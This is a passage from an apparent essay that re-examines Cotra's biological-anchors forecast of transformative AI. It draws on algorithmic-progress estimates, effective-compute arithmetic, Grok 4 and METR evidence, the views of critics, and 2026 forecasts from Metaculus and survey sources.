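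Byrnes tests his account on GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving could come from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better training data (8), better learning methods (5) and more efficient use of the chips (2.5). Without the hardware factor, the saving is a hundredfold in seven years, or slightly less than twofold a year. His split is a guess, but the overall rate falls between Cotra's and Epoch AI's.

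For a forecaster, compute savings from better data matter as much as savings from better network designs, as long as they also help the largest models. Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, often doesn't, because it reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but not the compute needed to reach new ones. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the abilities of BERT, an earlier language model, with 3 percent of the training compute, but this required training BERT first.

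Some savings in compute also depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending both trends to 10²³ FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold, although the researchers ran no experiment above 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even if nobody had invented anything after the transformer, a survey of models would still have shown algorithms improving every year as companies built larger transformers.

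Cotra's 30 percent was still too low, because she was estimating how fast the compute requirement would fall for any reason. The source of the algorithmic gain does matter for the years ahead, because Crox's calculation multiplies growth in compute by growth in algorithms as if each could continue without the other. If part of the algorithmic gain comes from building larger models, the gain will shrink when companies stop building larger ones.

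### What a wrong anchor costs

At a constant growth rate, the wait for a given amount of effective compute is

years = log(required FLOP ÷ current FLOP) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Starting from the 10²⁷ FLOP that Crox assumes for late 2024, the four growth rates and two requirements give these waits:

| Yearly growth | Years to 10³⁶ FLOP | Years to 10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 23 | 13 |
| 3.6-fold | 16 | 9 |
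| 10.7-fold | 9 | 5 |
| 12-fold | 8 | 5 |

Lowering the requirement by four orders of magnitude brings the forecast forward by ten years at 2.5-fold annual growth, but by less than four years at 12-fold growth. An anchor that is ten times too high delays the forecast by two and a half years at the slower rate and by 11 months at the faster one. Errors in estimates based on the brain therefore matter less when the forecast assumes faster growth.

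Starting from the end of 2024, 12-fold growth reaches the higher requirement in 2033 and the lower one in 2029. Crox's full model gave late 2034 and late 2028, so this simple formula accounts for most of what determines his dates. It works less well for slow growth, because the full model then has many more years in which investment and AI research assistants can speed up progress.

The accuracy of a brain-based anchor matters more once growth in effective compute slows. Crox doubts that companies can keep expanding physical compute at the present pace much beyond 2030, when each of the leading ones would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year for six years and 2.5-fold a year after that, reaching 10³² FLOP still takes five years, but reaching 10³⁶ takes 12 years instead of eight.

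### What Grok 4 rules out

If a model's training compute exceeds a biological anchor's estimate of what transformative AI requires, and the model isn't transformative, that is evidence against the anchor. Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra calculated for a brain over 32 years of life. This rules out the idea that present methods need only as much computation as a person uses while growing up, though some unknown method might need so little. Cotra never relied on the raw figure, and her adjusted median of 10²⁸ FLOP was far higher.

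Her adjusted anchors are harder to test because they assume the algorithms of 2020. Grok 4 had five more years of progress behind it, so the comparison needs its effective compute in 2020 terms, and that depends on the disputed rate:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Grok 4's effective compute, 2020 terms | Medians it has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | None |
| 3-fold | 10²⁹ FLOP | Lifetime anchor |
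| 10-fold | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP | Lifetime and short-horizon anchors |

If algorithms improved threefold a year, Grok 4 is evidence against the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave only 5 percent of the weight. If they improved tenfold a year, it is also evidence against the lower half of the short-horizon anchor, which she gave 20 percent. The medium-horizon anchor, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, is untested in every row.

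Fast algorithmic progress therefore has two opposite effects on the forecast. It means that any given requirement would be met sooner, but also that companies have already used far more effective compute than Cotra expected without producing transformative AI, which suggests that the requirement is higher. Alexander ignores the second effect when he says one corrected input would have brought the forecast very close, because he corrects the growth rate and leaves the anchors alone. The second effect is the smaller one so far, because Cotra put most of her probability on requirements that no model has reached.

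He also thinks that METR's measurements rule out the short-horizon anchor, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But METR's time horizon measures something different from Cotra's horizon length. METR, which tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR put this at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Cotra's horizon length is how long it takes to get feedback during training. A student who is corrected every few minutes may later write a thesis that takes three years, but you can't tell from those three years how often the student was corrected.

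A model that can do a day's work after learning mostly by predicting the next word would be some evidence for short horizons. But developers now also train models on long tasks where the reward comes only at the end, so success at long tasks isn't conclusive. A direct test would require developers' records of how they split training compute between tasks with quick feedback and tasks with slow feedback.

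### Did the critics do better?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was little more than an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. By his figures, the model gives transformative AI a 34 percent chance this century if prices never fall, 52 percent if they fall almost a thousandfold, and 78 percent if they fall as much as Cotra assumed. Alexander thinks this criticism was wrong, because AI now seems likely to arrive before computing stops getting cheaper.

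Nostalgebraist made a more useful point in passing, that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers. This matters because, in the same figures, each extra order of magnitude adds about six percentage points, wherever it comes from, and algorithms can supply it as well as chips. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that her compute requirements span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and doubts that the report should make anyone much less uncertain about the date.

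Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published his own version of Cotra's model in 2022 and got a median of 2036. He assumed that the compute requirement would halve every 1.3 to 1.6 years, whereas Cotra had assumed every 2 to 3.5 years. Later data supported this correction, though he had two more years of evidence than she did. He also assumed that a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's computing power, whereas Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's computing power. In her formula, that thirtyfold cut lowers the training requirement about 500-fold, so his earlier date can't be used to test either correction separately.

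His broader complaint was that the model was overconfident because it used fixed rates for prices and algorithms instead of ranges that change over time. The formula for waiting times supports this. With physical compute growing 2.8-fold a year, going from 10²⁷ to 10³⁶ FLOP takes 16 years if algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, but ten years if they improve threefold. A forecaster who considered both rates plausible would have given early dates much more weight. Cotra's model gave a probability of less than 10 percent to AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

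If those forecasters are right, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too late. He had expected AI before 2050 because people would look for better methods in the meantime. Alexander credits him with the right conclusion but thinks the reason was different, since deep learning produced results sooner than Cotra expected and no other method has replaced it.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the way models improve did change. Newer models improve by doing more computation while they work out an answer (test-time compute). Each earlier generation of GPT used about a hundred times more training compute than the one before, but GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4. The paper argues that this is the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant, because Cotra's forecast depends on training compute as the measure of progress.

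A commenter replied that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute. Both have a point. Progress has depended less on training compute than Cotra's model implies, which weakens any biological anchor measured in training compute. But reasoning models are still large networks trained by gradient descent, so they are a much smaller change than Yudkowsky's example, the move from evolution to gradient descent.

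*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* also objects to the method. Rough estimates often work because their errors partly cancel. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically give a combined error of less than a factor of five. Cancellation doesn't help if one of the quantities is irrelevant to the answer, and the essay cites the nematodes that dominate Cotra's evolution anchor as an example. This is a fair criticism of any defence based on cancellation, but it doesn't show that the middle anchor is wrong.

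Karnofsky would score the report differently, because he used it as an upper bound, to argue that transformative AI probably wouldn't arrive much later than 2050. Arrival in 2032 would fit that claim. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, his answer to Yudkowsky, also treats the anchors as one aid to forecasting among others. His position is consistent with what he wrote before the forecast dates began to move, but that standard is easy to meet, since early arrival can never refute an upper bound.

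Neither side has won outright. Cotra was right that scaling up known methods would take AI a long way, and her estimate of the compute companies would use in 2025 was nearly exact. Yudkowsky seems to have been right that her date was too late, but he offered no median or probabilities to compare with hers. He also suspected that a GPT model the size of a brain would stop at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Later models have gone well past GPT-4, with help from reasoning training as well as size. No result so far has tested their deepest disagreement, which was over whether the brain's computation indicates how much training a machine needs.

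Even the judgment that 2050 is too late is based on newer forecasts rather than on anything that has happened. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that the field has no body of forecasts with known outcomes to calibrate against. If AI progress stalls in 2028, Cotra's 2020 median may look sensible again.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts still differ by about two decades, partly because they are for different milestones. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey with a stricter definition, under which AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among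 experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the most recent large survey cited in the RAND report, AI researchers gave 2047 as the date when machines will outperform people at every task, 13 years sooner than in the previous survey. They gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, so changing the definition can move a forecast by much more than any of the corrections to Cotra's model.

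| Forecast | What it dates | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| Crox, 2025 | Automation of the whole economy | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| Superforecasters, June 2026 | AI better than most professionals, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI researchers, latest survey in the RAND report | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
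| Experts, June 2026 | AI better than most professionals, if before 2100 | 2050 |

Forecasters now rely on biology much less than they did. When Epoch AI combined several published models into one forecast a few years ago, it gave Cotra's report half the weight. Crox's update no longer uses her compute requirement, but it keeps Davidson's estimate of the distance between partial and full automation, which drew partly on animal behaviour. Forecasters who extend METR's trend still compare AI with people, but they measure hours of skilled work and don't need a figure for the brain. The surveys and Metaculus let people reason however they like, so some may still be comparing AI with the brain when they choose a year.
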